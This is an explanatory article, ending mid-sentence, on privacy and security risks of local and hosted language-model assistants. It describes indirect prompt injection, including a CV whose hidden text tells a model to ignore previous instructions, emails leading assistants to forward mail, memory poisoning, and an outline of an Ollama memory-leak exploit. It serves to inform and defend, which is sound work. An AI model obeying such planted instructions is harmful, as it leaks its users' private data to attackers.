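# Security and privacy risks of local and networked language-model assistants with memory and tools

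## What are local and networked assistants, and what can go wrong?

A language-model assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Some assistants run entirely on their owner's computer, while others send every request over the internet to a company that runs the model on its own servers. Both kinds may keep notes between conversations, search the web, and act through other programs such as email or a calendar. Each of these features affects who can see the user's data and how easily an outsider can make the assistant act against its user.

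A local model runs on hardware the user controls. It is almost always an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, also called parameters). A hosted model runs on a provider's servers and receives each prompt over the network. A networked assistant is any assistant that exchanges data with the outside world, through a hosted model, web access or connected tools. An assistant can therefore use a local model and still be networked, a case that the common choice between "local" and "cloud" leaves out.

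### The parts of an assistant

The model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The text it takes in, called the context window, has a limited length. Using the model does not change its parameters (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, *Inference After Coding Agents*, 2026), so the model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

The harness is the software around the model, and it does everything the model does not. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompt and runs the tools, which are functions such as reading a file or searching the web. It also manages persistent memory, a file or database that holds information from one conversation for use in later ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)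 describes the context window as short-term memory and the database as long-term memory. The comparison is useful, but a stored note has no effect until the harness copies it back into the context window.

Suppose a user types "summarise my unread email and draft replies". Products differ in the details, but the request goes roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles the context. It puts in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, any relevant notes from memory, and the request.
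2. The model reads all this and, instead of an answer, writes a tool call: a piece of text in a fixed format that names the mail tool and asks for unread messages.
3. The harness checks that the user has permitted the tool, fetches the messages from the mail account, and adds their text to the context.
4. The model reads the enlarged context. It may call for more, such as an earlier message in a thread or Thursday's calendar, and then the harness goes round the loop again.
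5. The model writes the summary, along with a tool call for each reply. The harness saves the drafts and shows the user the summary.
6. The harness may store a note for next time, for instance that Priya is the user's accountant.

In step 3, text from strangers enters the same context window as the user's request, so anyone who knows the user's address can put words there. By step 6, parts of the user's correspondence are in the drafts, the memory store, and whatever logs the harness or the model's provider keeps. If an outsider's words also reach the memory store, they can affect later conversations. Researchers call this attack memory poisoning.

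### Four choices and four common options

The parts of this sequence can run in different places, so someone has to decide where the model runs, where the memory is stored, what content comes in, and what can go out. An outbound channel is any route by which the assistant can send data, such as an email, a web request, or even an image that loads from a remote address.

Real products mix local and networked components. Ollama, a program for running models, works with models on the user's machine or on the company's servers. The company says that it doesn't see prompts sent to local models, and that it processes prompts sent to its cloud models without storing them. Users can turn off the cloud features, but they then lose web search as well as the cloud models. The desktop launcher Raycast can use a local model through Ollama. According to Raycast's *Local Models*, prompts and responses then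 stay on the user's machine, except when a tool such as image generation has to run on Raycast's servers. These are the vendors' own accounts, but even if they are accurate, an assistant with a local model may still use tools that run on a remote server.

Four deployment options cover most of what people actually use.

| Option | Model computes on | Memory sits on | What comes in | What can go out |
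|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline local model | User's machine | User's machine | Files the user supplies | Nothing over the network |
| Local model with web access | User's machine | User's machine | Files, web pages, tool results | Search queries, web requests, anything the tools can send |
| Local agent with a hosted model | Provider's servers | User's machine, with copies in prompts | Files, web pages, tool results | Every prompt, and anything the tools can send |
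| Fully hosted assistant | Provider's servers | Provider's servers | Uploads, web pages, connected accounts | Every prompt and upload, and anything the tools can send |

To handle the email request with an offline local model, the user has to export the messages to a file and copy the drafts back by hand, because the model cannot fetch mail. But nothing the user types into a chat leaves the device, according to LM Studio's *Offline Operation*, a manual page for another program that runs downloaded models. A malicious message in the exported file could still distort the summary, but it could not make the model send anything out.

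A local model with web or tool access can do the whole job. LM Studio, for example, lets users connect local models to MCP servers, which are add-ons that provide tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. No model provider sees the mail, but strangers' text still reaches the assistant automatically, and the assistant now has ways to send data out.

Coding agents, which read and write files and run programs, are usually local agents with a hosted model. Claude Code and the Codex CLI are examples. The harness runs on the user's laptop, where the files and stored notes are also kept, but it sends the provider whatever the model needs to read. For the email request, this is the full text of the unread messages, which the harness generally sends again on each pass through the loop. With a fully hosted assistant, the provider also runs the harness and holds the memory and the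 permission to open the mail account.

### Why home hardware limits the model

A user who cares about privacy might want to run a model at home, but the largest open-weight models usually need more memory than a home computer has. The weights must stay in memory while the model runs, and their size is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that GLM-5.1, an open model with 754 billion parameters, needs about 1.5 terabytes at the common 16 bits per weight. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top consumer graphics card in a comparison by Javat and Kazakov (2026), *Silicon Showdown*, has 32 gigabytes.

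Quantisation narrows the gap by storing the weights at lower precision, typically 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, much like rounding measurements to fewer decimal places. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025) puts the usual reduction in size at four to eight times, with little loss of quality, and notes that a model of about 30 billion parameters fits on a single RTX 5090 at around 6 bits. But a model with a trillion parameters still takes up about half a terabyte at 4 bits, and Javat and Kazakov warn that using fewer bits than that degrades the model.

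Fitting the model into memory is only half the problem. To produce each token, the computer has to read the weights from memory, which puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives an example. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up about 38 gigabytes. Apple's M4 Max chip reads 400 gigabytes a second, so it can produce 10 or 11 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person to chat with. An H100, a data-centre card, manages about 90, at twenty times the cost. (Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. This eases the limit on speed, but the whole model still has to be in memory.)

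Those 38 gigabytes do not fit on a 32-gigabyte card. The owner can move part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory, but the link between that memory and the card carries only 32 to 64 gigabytes a second, compared with about 1,800 on the card itself. Javat and Kazakov put the loss of speed at over 90%. Apple's machines avoid this problem because the processor and graphics share up to 512 gigabytes of memory. Cheaper machines are much slower. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) reports that a 4-bit model with 27 billion parameters, too big for the graphics cards in two ordinary PCs, ran on their main processors at 2.36 and 0.62 tokens a second. A 300-token draft reply would take about two minutes on the faster PC and eight on the slower one.

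Local models are usually small or heavily quantised, although the definition does not require this. When a local assistant does badly on a security test, the cause may be the size of its model rather than where the model runs.

### Who can end up with the data

Data leakage is any flow of the user's information to a party who should not have it, with or without an attacker. Four recipients need to be considered separately, because measures that prevent leakage to one often don't prevent it to another.

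The provider of a hosted model receives the prompt by design. The user chose to send it, so the transfer alone is not leakage. Leakage occurs if the provider keeps, reads or passes on more than the user agreed to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists among its attackers an insider or operator with privileged access to logs, prompts or stored data. Running a model locally removes the model's provider as a possible source of leakage, but not the providers of any online tools.

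An outside attacker has no access to the machine or the account, and instead writes something that the assistant will read. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) gives two examples that closely resemble the email request. In one, an assistant inside an email program forwards certain messages to an attacker's inbox. In the other, the assistant requests a web address that the attacker controls and includes the user's data in the request. Both attacks need an outbound channel. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of such a channel, private data and untrusted content in one assistant the "lethal trifecta".

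Another user or program on the same machine may also gain access to the data. LM Studio can act as a server that answers requests from the same computer or the local network, which is useful for connecting other software but gives the owner another access point to secure. Any account or program with the right permissions can read memory files on disk. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, and it can expose more data because more of it stays on the user's machine.

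The last risk is that the assistant includes private information in an ordinary message to the wrong person. For example, it might draft a reply to the user's landlord saying that Tuesday won't work because of a hospital appointment, which it found in another email. This can happen without an attacker and with every part of the system working as designed, because both emails are in the context window and the model can use details from either one.

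Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that anyone evaluating privacy has to specify whether the data is in the model's weights, the context window, a document store, logs, memories or tool outputs. For example, strict access rules on a document store don't protect a password that a developer has written into the system prompt.

### Prompt injection and how researchers measure it

The outside attacker's main technique is prompt injection, getting a model to treat the attacker's text as instructions. NIST defines direct prompt injection as an attack by the system's main user, who types instructions that compete with those of the application's developer. For example, a customer might talk a shop's chatbot into revealing its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content the assistant will read, such as a web page, document or email, and the user is often the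 victim. Indirect injection is the greater worry for a personal assistant, because its user has little reason to attack it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an example of prompt injection in December 2025. A recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database separately, as a value, which the database never runs as a command.

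Language models have no equivalent. The system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email may deserve very different levels of trust, but the harness joins them into one sequence of tokens, and the same layers of the network process all of it, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains. Developers label each part with its source and train models to give some sources priority over others. This helps, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces successful attacks to models that infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, even when the label contradicts it. A model can therefore give an email that sounds like the user some of the trust it gives the user.

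David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges tricks into misusing them. If the model can always be tricked this way, it is sensible to limit its privileges.

Models often ignore the instructions that attackers plant, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* rightly separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. Researchers report success as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. If testers send an assistant 100 malicious emails and it forwards private mail in 12 cases, the rate is 12%.

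*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a measured attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers chose, how they configured the system, and whether they counted single tries or the best of many. For example, an attack that works 1% of the time on each independent try has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. A judge that counts a malicious draft as a success will report a higher rate than one that counts the draft only if the assistant sends it.

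## Does running the model on your own computer keep your data private?

Running a model locally keeps prompts away from a model provider, but other software on the machine can still expose them. Prompts and replies pass through a chat application, a server program and the operating system, any of which may copy them, save them or let another program read them.

Tests support the promise that running a model locally keeps your prompts from the provider. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) ran 205 sessions with Ollama in an isolated network environment and saw no attempts to reach an outside address. A similar test of LM Studio also found no prompts leaving the machine. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* does, however, allow the company to collect some usage data, such as the app's version and the number of requests.

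A user can give up this protection by accident, though. Ollama's hosted models use the same commands as local ones and appear in the same list, according to the announcement that introduced them, *Cloud models* (2025). Hosted models have "cloud" in their names, as in `qwen3-coder:480b-cloud`, and run on the company's servers. Turning off the cloud features rules out this mistake.

### Testing the software around the model

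Ibrahim and colleagues built LLAnalyzer, a set of tests for four points at which the local software can expose a prompt: while loading a model, in memory, on disk, and between clients (people or programs that send requests) of the same server. They put a new random identifier in each prompt and later searched for it in places where the prompt should no longer have been. An exact match showed which request the text had come from.

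The tests used four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, all quantised to about 4 bits. Most of the experiments ran on llama.cpp, the open-source engine at the core of LM Studio and Ollama.

Ibrahim and colleagues considered three attackers. The first supplies a malicious model file. The second is an ordinary program running under the user's account, such as an editor plug-in or a small utility. The third is a client with a valid server key but no other access to the machine. None starts with control of the operating system, since an attacker with that control could already read everything.

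### Malicious model files

Users download model files from strangers, and a program that reads such a file without proper checks can corrupt or expose its own memory. Ibrahim and colleagues tested llama.cpp's file reader by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many malformed inputs and watching for errors. In 24 hours and more than 12 million runs, they saw no crashes or memory errors, and no malformed file loaded. llama.cpp also rejected about a hundred broken files they had made by hand.

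This is a good result for one piece of software, but it doesn't show that model files are safe in general. Ollama has its own loading code, which had a serious flaw before version 0.17.1. *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how an attack would work. The attacker uploads a model file that declares more data than it contains. While quantising the model, Ollama reads past the end of the data and copies whatever comes next in memory into the new model. The attacker then has Ollama upload that model to a server the attacker controls. The stolen memory may include passwords for other services, system prompts and other users' conversations.

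Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, reports in its advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that the whole attack takes only three requests, none of which needs a password. LLAnalyzer could not have found this flaw, because the fuzzing covered llama.cpp's reader and the other tests used Ollama 0.20.5, which already had the fix. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite two other memory flaws in llama.cpp that became public in 2026, and they limit their own result to the inputs they tried.

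The risk the Ollama flaw posed to a lone user depended on who could send requests to the program. NVD and Ollama both give the default address as 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to reach itself. Cyera states that Ollama accepts connections from the whole network by default, but Ollama's documentation is the better authority on its own settings. The program also refuses requests from browser extensions unless the user allows them. With these defaults, the attack had to come from something already running on the machine, whereas any client of a shared server could have carried it out.

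### What stays in memory

A prompt can remain in memory after the model has finished its answer. In LLAnalyzer's tests, each prompt left 13 or 14 readable copies behind. Ibrahim and colleagues then had twelve clients use the same server one after another and examined its memory at the end. They recovered 110 copies of prompts, from 11 of the 12 clients.

The server makes these copies during ordinary processing. It decodes the incoming request, extracts the text, inserts it into the model's chat template and converts the result into tokens, and several of these steps make a new copy. When the server no longer needs a copy, it marks that memory as free without erasing it, so the text stays there until the program happens to write something else over it.

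Ibrahim and colleagues tried sanitising the memory, which means overwriting it after use. Their patch cleared selected text buffers and the KV cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for text it has already read. The number of copies fell from 110 to 78, and the amount of recovered text fell by 69%, but prompts from 11 of the 12 clients were still in memory. Clearing the cache changed response times by less than 0.6%. The difficulty is finding every copy, because one remaining copy is enough to reveal a prompt.

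Moving part of the work to a graphics card didn't solve the problem either, because the main processor still runs the steps that copy the text. Stopping the server removed the prompts from the memory that LLAnalyzer could examine, but some may survive in the swap file, disk space the operating system uses when memory runs short. Murtuza (2026) notes in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* that investigators can search this file.

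The figure of 11 in 12 comes from a single sequence of clients, so the exact proportion is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 64.6% to 98.5%). The evidence that prompts remain in memory is much stronger, because they did so in repeated runs and with several models.

If only one person uses the server, all the earlier "clients" are that person. The attacker would have to be another program on the machine, and whether it can read the server's memory depends on the operating system's settings. A program with that much access can often read the user's documents too, so what it gains from the leftover copies is mainly text the user never saved. The copies matter more on a shared server, where one attack can reveal what many people wrote. They also make flaws like Ollama's, which let an attacker copy whatever is in memory, more harmful.

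### What stays on disk

Ibrahim and colleagues searched LM Studio's and Ollama's files for prompts. With the default settings they tested, LM Studio wrote prompts to a log in plain text, where they were still readable days later. This happened because a setting called `logSensitiveData` was on. After the researchers turned it off and restarted the program, new prompts no longer appeared in the files they searched. They found no prompts in Ollama's files.

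Murtuza's study gives a less favourable picture of Ollama. It entered ten prompts into each of three programs on Windows and Linux, shut the machines down and examined their disks as a police investigator might. A plain-text history file contained all the prompts typed into Ollama's command-line chat, but not those that other software sent through Ollama's programming interface. This may explain why LLAnalyzer found nothing, although Murtuza also used an older version of Ollama (0.11.8).

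Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and their answers from LM Studio, along with the times and the name of the model. These came from the saved chat history, which most users want to keep and which is separate from the log that LLAnalyzer found. Turning off the log may therefore still leave the conversations on the computer. llama.cpp left the least behind. When Murtuza typed prompts into its interactive mode, none of them were saved to disk.

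According to Murtuza, LM Studio keeps copies of uploaded files and of the text it extracts from them, and these may remain after the user deletes the chat or the original document. If someone exports a week of email for an offline model to summarise and then deletes the export, all of that email may still be in LM Studio's folders.

This failure should concern a lone user more than the others LLAnalyzer found. Reading a text file takes no special skill, and the file survives a restart. A thief, a repair technician or a relative who uses the same account could open it, and a backup service might upload it with the rest of the home folder. Disk encryption helps if someone steals a laptop that is switched off, but it doesn't stop a program from reading the file while the user is logged in.

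### When several people share a server

A family or a small office may run one model server for everyone. LLAnalyzer's worst results concern this arrangement.

llama.cpp's server can save the state of a conversation and restore it later, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again. The feature is available only if the operator has chosen a folder for the saved files. Ibrahim and colleagues set up two clients, each with its own valid key. The first had a conversation containing a secret and saved it. The second then asked the server to restore that conversation, and this worked in 200 of 200 trials. The server checked that the second client had a valid key, but did not check whose conversation it was.

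The researchers asked each model to continue the restored conversation to see whether its answers would also reveal the secret. The models repeated the secret in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen did so every time, Nemotron half the time, and Phi-4 once in 50 trials. The server had already given one client's conversation to another by then, so Phi-4's low rate should not be treated as protection.

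The server can also reveal earlier prompts through its speed. When a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the server reuses its intermediate results for that text, so the answer starts sooner. With Qwen, the average wait was 47 milliseconds when the server had already processed the beginning of the prompt and 1,150 milliseconds when it had not. A client can therefore test a guess about how someone else's prompt began by sending the guess and timing the response.

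This test separated old beginnings from new ones perfectly for all four models, even over a real internet connection with a round trip of about 78 milliseconds. In simulations it still worked perfectly when network delays varied by 100 milliseconds, and became less accurate at 500. The attacker learns only whether a particular guess is right. That is enough to confirm that someone has submitted a standard form with a certain name at the top, but it would be a slow way to discover a text that the attacker cannot predict. (Researchers have also demonstrated timing attacks on hosted services.)

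Neither attack affects someone who is the server's only client, but some people who believe they are the only client have left the server open to the internet.

### Local servers open to the internet

Someone who wants to use Ollama from a phone or another computer can change the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting so that Ollama accepts connections from other machines. If no firewall or router blocks outside traffic, anyone on the internet can then use the server, because Ollama doesn't require a password.

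On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues searched for such servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They found 32,723 running Ollama and 1,221 running llama.cpp. Other counts of Ollama servers range from about a thousand to 300,000.

The longest study is *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys. It recorded 175,108 different hosts over 293 days, but 36% appeared only once, and about 23,000 persistent hosts accounted for most of the activity. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a post by the blogger insecurestack, repeated a Shodan search that the security group Cisco Talos had made seven months earlier and found over twenty times as many servers. The blogger attributes part of the increase to improvements in Shodan's indexing.

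| Count by | Date | What the number covers | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, as cited by insecurestack | September 2025 | Shodan search | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS | Published January 2026 | Every host seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS | Published January 2026 | Persistent core | About 23,000 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan search | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Company's estimate | About 300,000 |
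| Ibrahim and colleagues | July 2026 | Shodan search | 32,723 |

The counts from the 2026 searches are fairly close to the size of the persistent core, which suggests that about 25,000 to 35,000 Ollama servers were reachable at any given time in 2026. Many more were open at some point during the year. SentinelLABS places about a third of the servers on the networks of the largest cloud companies, so not all of them were in people's homes.

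These are counts of open servers, and nobody knows how many of their owners have lost data. A stranger who finds an open server can run its models at the owner's expense and, in some cases, read its system prompt. If the software is older than version 0.17.1, the stranger can also steal the contents of the server's memory.

SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. A tool call does nothing without a harness, the software that executes it, and the scan could not show how many of these servers had one connected to anything valuable. SentinelLABS therefore goes too far in concluding that these hosts can run code and reach other systems.

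### Assistants built into the operating system

The private text discussed so far is whatever the user chose to type or attach. Apple, Google and Microsoft now build AI into their operating systems, so the user no longer decides for each prompt what the model can access. It may be able to draw on messages, calendars, documents and the screen.

Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, argue that a user who knows processing is local knows where the computation happens and little else. They draw on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness has not agreed to tell an employer. On this view, an assistant can breach someone's privacy by using a fact from one part of that person's life in another, even if the fact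 never leaves the computer.

Consider an assistant that prepares its user for a work meeting and offers to write a follow-up email. The user's personal mail mentions medical leave. Chung and Badhe distinguish six kinds of failure, and all six could happen here:

- The assistant reads the personal mail, although the task requires only the meeting's own documents (access expansion).
- It brings the medical leave into the notes for the meeting (context collapse).
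- It combines the leave with a gap in the calendar and works out a diagnosis that no document mentions (inference amplification).
- It saves the diagnosis, and the fact turns up months later in an unrelated task (persistence and secondary use).
- It mentions the leave in the follow-up email (actionable disclosure).
- A software update gives it access to more sources than the user agreed to (governance drift).

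Of these failures, only the email has to leave the machine. The others can still do harm because other people may see the screen or use the device. Chung and Badhe give the examples of an abuse survivor whose partner can search the assistant's history and an employee whose company manages the laptop. Local storage offers these people little protection, since whoever they need privacy from already has access to the computer.

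### Microsoft Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and stores everything in a searchable database on the PC. When Microsoft announced it in May 2024, critics objected that it was on by default and that its database was not secure, and Microsoft delayed the release. According to Engadget's *Microsoft's Recall and improved Windows search start rolling out*, the redesigned version stays off until the user turns it on. It still processes data locally, but it keeps that data in a protected enclave, which other software cannot read directly, and uses Windows Hello, the system's fingerprint and face check.

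In April 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah published a tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, that extracts Recall's data anyway. It waits in the background until the user opens Recall and passes the Windows Hello check. It then requests the data from the program that displays the screenshots, which receives them already decrypted. Maruccia explains in *Open-source tool decrypts all private data collected by Windows Recall* that the tool doesn't break the encryption and needs no administrator rights. Hagenah concluded that Recall does protect the data in storage, but that the protection ends too early.

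Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*, it said the access was consistent with the intended protections and that each authorisation has a time limit. Hagenah says the tool can get round the limit by requesting the data repeatedly.

An ordinary program running under the user's account can copy the Recall history once the user has unlocked it. LLAnalyzer's memory tests assumed the same kind of attacker, but Recall holds far more data to steal. Malware on a PC without Recall can read existing files and watch the screen from then on, while on a PC with Recall it can also get messages and web pages the user viewed earlier and never saved. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reports that by October 2026 Microsoft was testing a more limited alternative,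 Context Vault.

### What the public documents leave open

Chung and Badhe also examined how much an outsider can establish about such features from what the companies publish. They chose four: the interfaces through which apps use the models built into Apple and Android devices, Recall, and, for comparison, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests on Apple's servers. Both work for Google, so they assessed their employer's product alongside those of two competitors. They used only public documents and tested no devices.

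They scored each feature from 0 to 3 on five kinds of control. A score of 1 means the documents support a broad control, such as a general permission. A 2 requires a control designed for that feature, and a 3 requires evidence that it works in practice. A 0 requires positive evidence that a control is absent or contradicted, so missing information counts as undetermined.

| Feature | Access to data | Limits on combining data | Retention | Tools and outside connections | Accountability |
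|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Android AICore with Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

These scores measure the evidence the companies have published, so a well-protected feature with thin documentation would score poorly. They also can't be used to rank the products, because Recall and Private Cloud Compute get identical scores even though Recall keeps a record of the user's screen and Private Cloud Compute is designed to keep nothing after answering a request.

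The first two columns are more informative. Every feature scores 1 in both because the documents describe only broad limits. For example, Recall lets users exclude particular apps and websites. But a user who lets it record both a work calendar and a personal inbox cannot tell from the documents what stops it from combining them, which is the failure in the meeting example.

Every entry in the fourth column is undetermined because the documents don't establish whether users get proper notice when a feature calls a tool or contacts another system. Microsoft states that Recall stores and analyses screenshots without using the cloud. Recall can still request information about web pages over the network, and feedback reports and diagnostic data follow separate routes. Chung and Badhe could not determine from the documents what users learn about the web requests, or when.

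Deleting a screenshot may also leave data behind. Recall turns each screenshot into extracted text, search index entries and numerical representations of its meaning, and backups may hold further copies. Chung and Badhe ask for evidence that deleting the screenshot removes all of these. Their proposed test, which is much like LLAnalyzer's, is to plant a unique phrase, delete the item that contains it, and search every store for what is left. They have not yet run it on any of the four features.

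## What does sending prompts to a provider expose?

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to a provider, but the server has to decrypt the prompt before the model can process it. After that, the user depends on the provider's rules for keeping data, and on whether courts, intruders or creditors can obtain the data despite those rules. An eavesdropper can also learn something from the encrypted traffic without decrypting it.

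### What a provider keeps

The rules can vary a good deal within one company. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out the terms for ChatGPT and for the API, the interface that other software uses to access OpenAI's models. The table lists these terms as of October 2025, and its last column shows which services came under a court order that year.

| Service | When OpenAI deletes data | Use for training | Under the 2025 court order |
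|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Within 30 days of the user deleting a chat | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Within 30 days for deleted or unsaved chats | Not by default | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Within 30 days of deletion; administrators decide how long to keep chats | Not by default | No |
| API | Logs after 30 days | Not by default | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Nothing to delete, because OpenAI never logs the data | Not by default | No |

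Business customers get better terms by default, while consumers have to find the training setting and delete old chats themselves. Zero data retention is the strongest option, but OpenAI offers it to business customers under a separate agreement, so it is little help to someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account. Customers have to trust OpenAI on all of this because they cannot inspect its systems to check that a deleted chat is gone.

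The 30-day limit has an exception for data that OpenAI must keep for legal or security reasons. In 2025 that exception covered most of its users.

### When a court wants the chats

In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, in case they contained evidence. Deleted chats disappeared from users' accounts, but OpenAI kept copies in a separate system that it says only a small legal and security team could open.

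The US order requiring OpenAI to preserve chats ended by agreement. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), from 26 September OpenAI no longer had to preserve newly deleted chats. It still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In October OpenAI said it was still storing some data from April to September 2025 and had not given it to anyone.

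The Times went further in a separate demand in the same lawsuit, asking first for 1.4 billion conversations and later for 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company appealed against the order to produce the 20 million, then complied after the district judge ruled. It first removed or masked personal details, and it limits what the Times can copy. The page is advocacy for OpenAI, but the company had no reason to invent a defeat. According to the same page, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was willing to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit.

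Masking names protects chats less than it protects most records. Even with names removed, a conversation that mentions a hospital appointment, a landlord and a street may identify its author to anyone who knows that person.

A court can also order someone to hand over a laptop, so running a model locally doesn't put chats beyond a court's reach. But the people whose chats OpenAI kept had nothing to do with the lawsuit between the two companies, which affected them only because OpenAI held their data.

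### A break-in at Anthropic

Providers are attractive targets. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems as part of a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried to break in for several days without success, then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours.

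The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach customers' messages or the model's replies, according to Inc. Russia, which cites the Washington Post. The company also found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

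The break-in reached business systems but not the systems that held conversations. This is only one case, and the people behind it wanted a reward and say they kept their access to a minimum. A criminal would have had more reason to keep going, since stored chat histories are worth more than a list of sales contacts. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, called the findings serious and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

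### When the provider goes bankrupt

A company's promises about user data may not hold after the company fails or is sold. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. The sale contract covers the content of users' chats as well as their accounts and profiles, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026).

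IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale. Character.AI had more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had told characters posing as therapists about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address. Character.AI had promised in its privacy policy not to sell personal information for money. The attorneys general warned that the contract did not require the buyer to honour the company's privacy commitments or its users' deletion requests.

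In early December, a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth about $32 million. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* quotes a Character.AI statement saying that the data is moving with the platform so that existing users can keep their accounts, and that no accounts or data of under-18s will transfer. The company can keep that last promise only to the extent that it knows which users are under 18.

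The sale still needs a judge's approval, and the hearing starts on 7 December 2026. Exame reports that the contract excludes data that Character.AI is legally required to delete before the sale closes because of a valid request. Adult users who want their chats excluded therefore have a reason to request deletion now.

### Browser assistants and trackers

Some assistants send data to companies the user has never heard of. *Big Help or Big Brother?*, a UC Davis paper presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, describes an audit of nine AI browser extensions. These extensions answer questions about whatever page is open, so they can see pages the user has logged in to read.

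The researchers visited public and private pages, including a health portal, asked each assistant extension ordinary questions, and examined what it sent out. Some sent only the text visible on the screen, while others sent the whole page, including medical history and diagnoses. Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax authority's website.

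Some of the data went to third parties. Merlin and TinaMind shared information with Google Analytics, and Merlin included the text of users' questions. HARPA.AI and MaxAI sent data to Mixpanel, whose tools can record and replay what someone does on a page.

The team also tested whether the assistants profiled the user. They browsed as a wealthy young Californian who liked horses, for instance by opening about ten pages of expensive vintage cars, and then asked "Am I rich?" They repeated their questions in a new tab to see whether the profile persisted. Monica and Sider used the profile in both tabs, HARPA.AI used it only in the original context, and TinaMind and Perplexity showed no profiling. But TinaMind was one of the extensions that sent data to Google Analytics, so an assistant that shows no sign of profiling may still send user data to a third party.

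Perplexity did best because its server fetched the page itself, without the user's login, and so received only what a stranger would see. This protects private pages, but the assistant can't help with them.

The audit led to recommendations for developers, extension stores and regulators, but the university's account mentions no fixes. Individual extensions may have changed since 2025. Still, an extension's maker, the model's provider and the analytics companies can be separate businesses with separate rules, so a strict retention policy at one does not apply to the others.

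### What encrypted replies reveal

An eavesdropper can sometimes work out what a conversation is about without decrypting any of it. This is a side-channel attack, one that uses a by-product of the system, here the size and timing of network packets. It works like this:

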